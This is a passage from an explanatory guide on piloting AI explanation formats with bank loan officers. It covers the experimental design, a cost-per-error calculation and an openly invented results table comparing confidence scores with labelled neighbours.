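If a format passes all four questions, the next step is to test it on the people who will use it. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and recommends testing them in context with a system's actual users. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes such a test at Feedzai, a financial company, where professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate.

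The bank in the loan example could run its pilot as follows:

1. **Conditions.** Randomly assign loan officers to see the advice alone, the advice with a confidence score, or the advice with labelled neighbours. Run all three groups at the same time.
2. **Cases.** Give each officer 10 right and 6 wrong predictions, drawn at random from a large set of past applications. Use the model's real errors, including those where the neighbours make the wrong prediction look convincing.
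3. **Answers.** Record a decision before and after the advice. If officers will see the advice from the start in real use, have some of them work that way in the pilot too.
4. **Smallest useful effect.** Decide in advance how much the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice must grow to justify the explanation.
5. **Test.** Estimate how much each addition changes that gap compared with advice alone, and compare the neighbours with the confidence score directly.

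The smallest useful effect should depend on how much time the explanation takes. Suppose the AI is right 85 percent of the time and reading the neighbours takes 30 seconds per application. If the neighbours reduce acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points and change nothing else, they prevent 1.5 errors per 100 applications and add 50 minutes of reading. That is about 33 minutes per error prevented, which is worthwhile for a large loan but perhaps not for a small one.

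Here are invented results for a bank that requires the gap to grow by at least 10 points. The last column shows the accuracy recalculated for an AI that is right 85 percent of the time.

| Condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | Accuracy in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 75% | 40% | 35 points | 72.8% |
| Confidence score | 80% | 36% | 44 points | 77.6% |
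| Labelled neighbours | 82% | 48% | 34 points | 77.5% |

With about 200 people per group, as in the earlier sample-size calculation, each change in the gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The neighbours changed the gap by −1 point, with an interval from −8 to 6. Even the top of this interval is below 10, so the bank should drop them. If the bank had tested only accuracy, it would have kept them, because they raised accuracy by almost 5 points. The confidence score increased the gap by 9 points (interval 2 to 16), so it improved discrimination, but the bank can't yet be sure that the improvement is large enough.

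A smaller pilot might produce an interval from −15 to 13 for the neighbours. The bank would then have no reason to pay for them, though they could still be useful. The bank could collect more data or use the cheaper option in the meantime. A bank with only 30 loan officers will probably get a result like this unless each officer works under several conditions.

Before dropping a format, the designer should check whether people failed to use a signal it contained. If the neighbours' outcomes differed between right and wrong predictions but officers ignored them, a plainer display might work, though it would need a new pilot. If the outcomes did not differ, changing the display can't help. Either way, an explanation that fails on the decision screen may still be useful to people who audit or debug the model.
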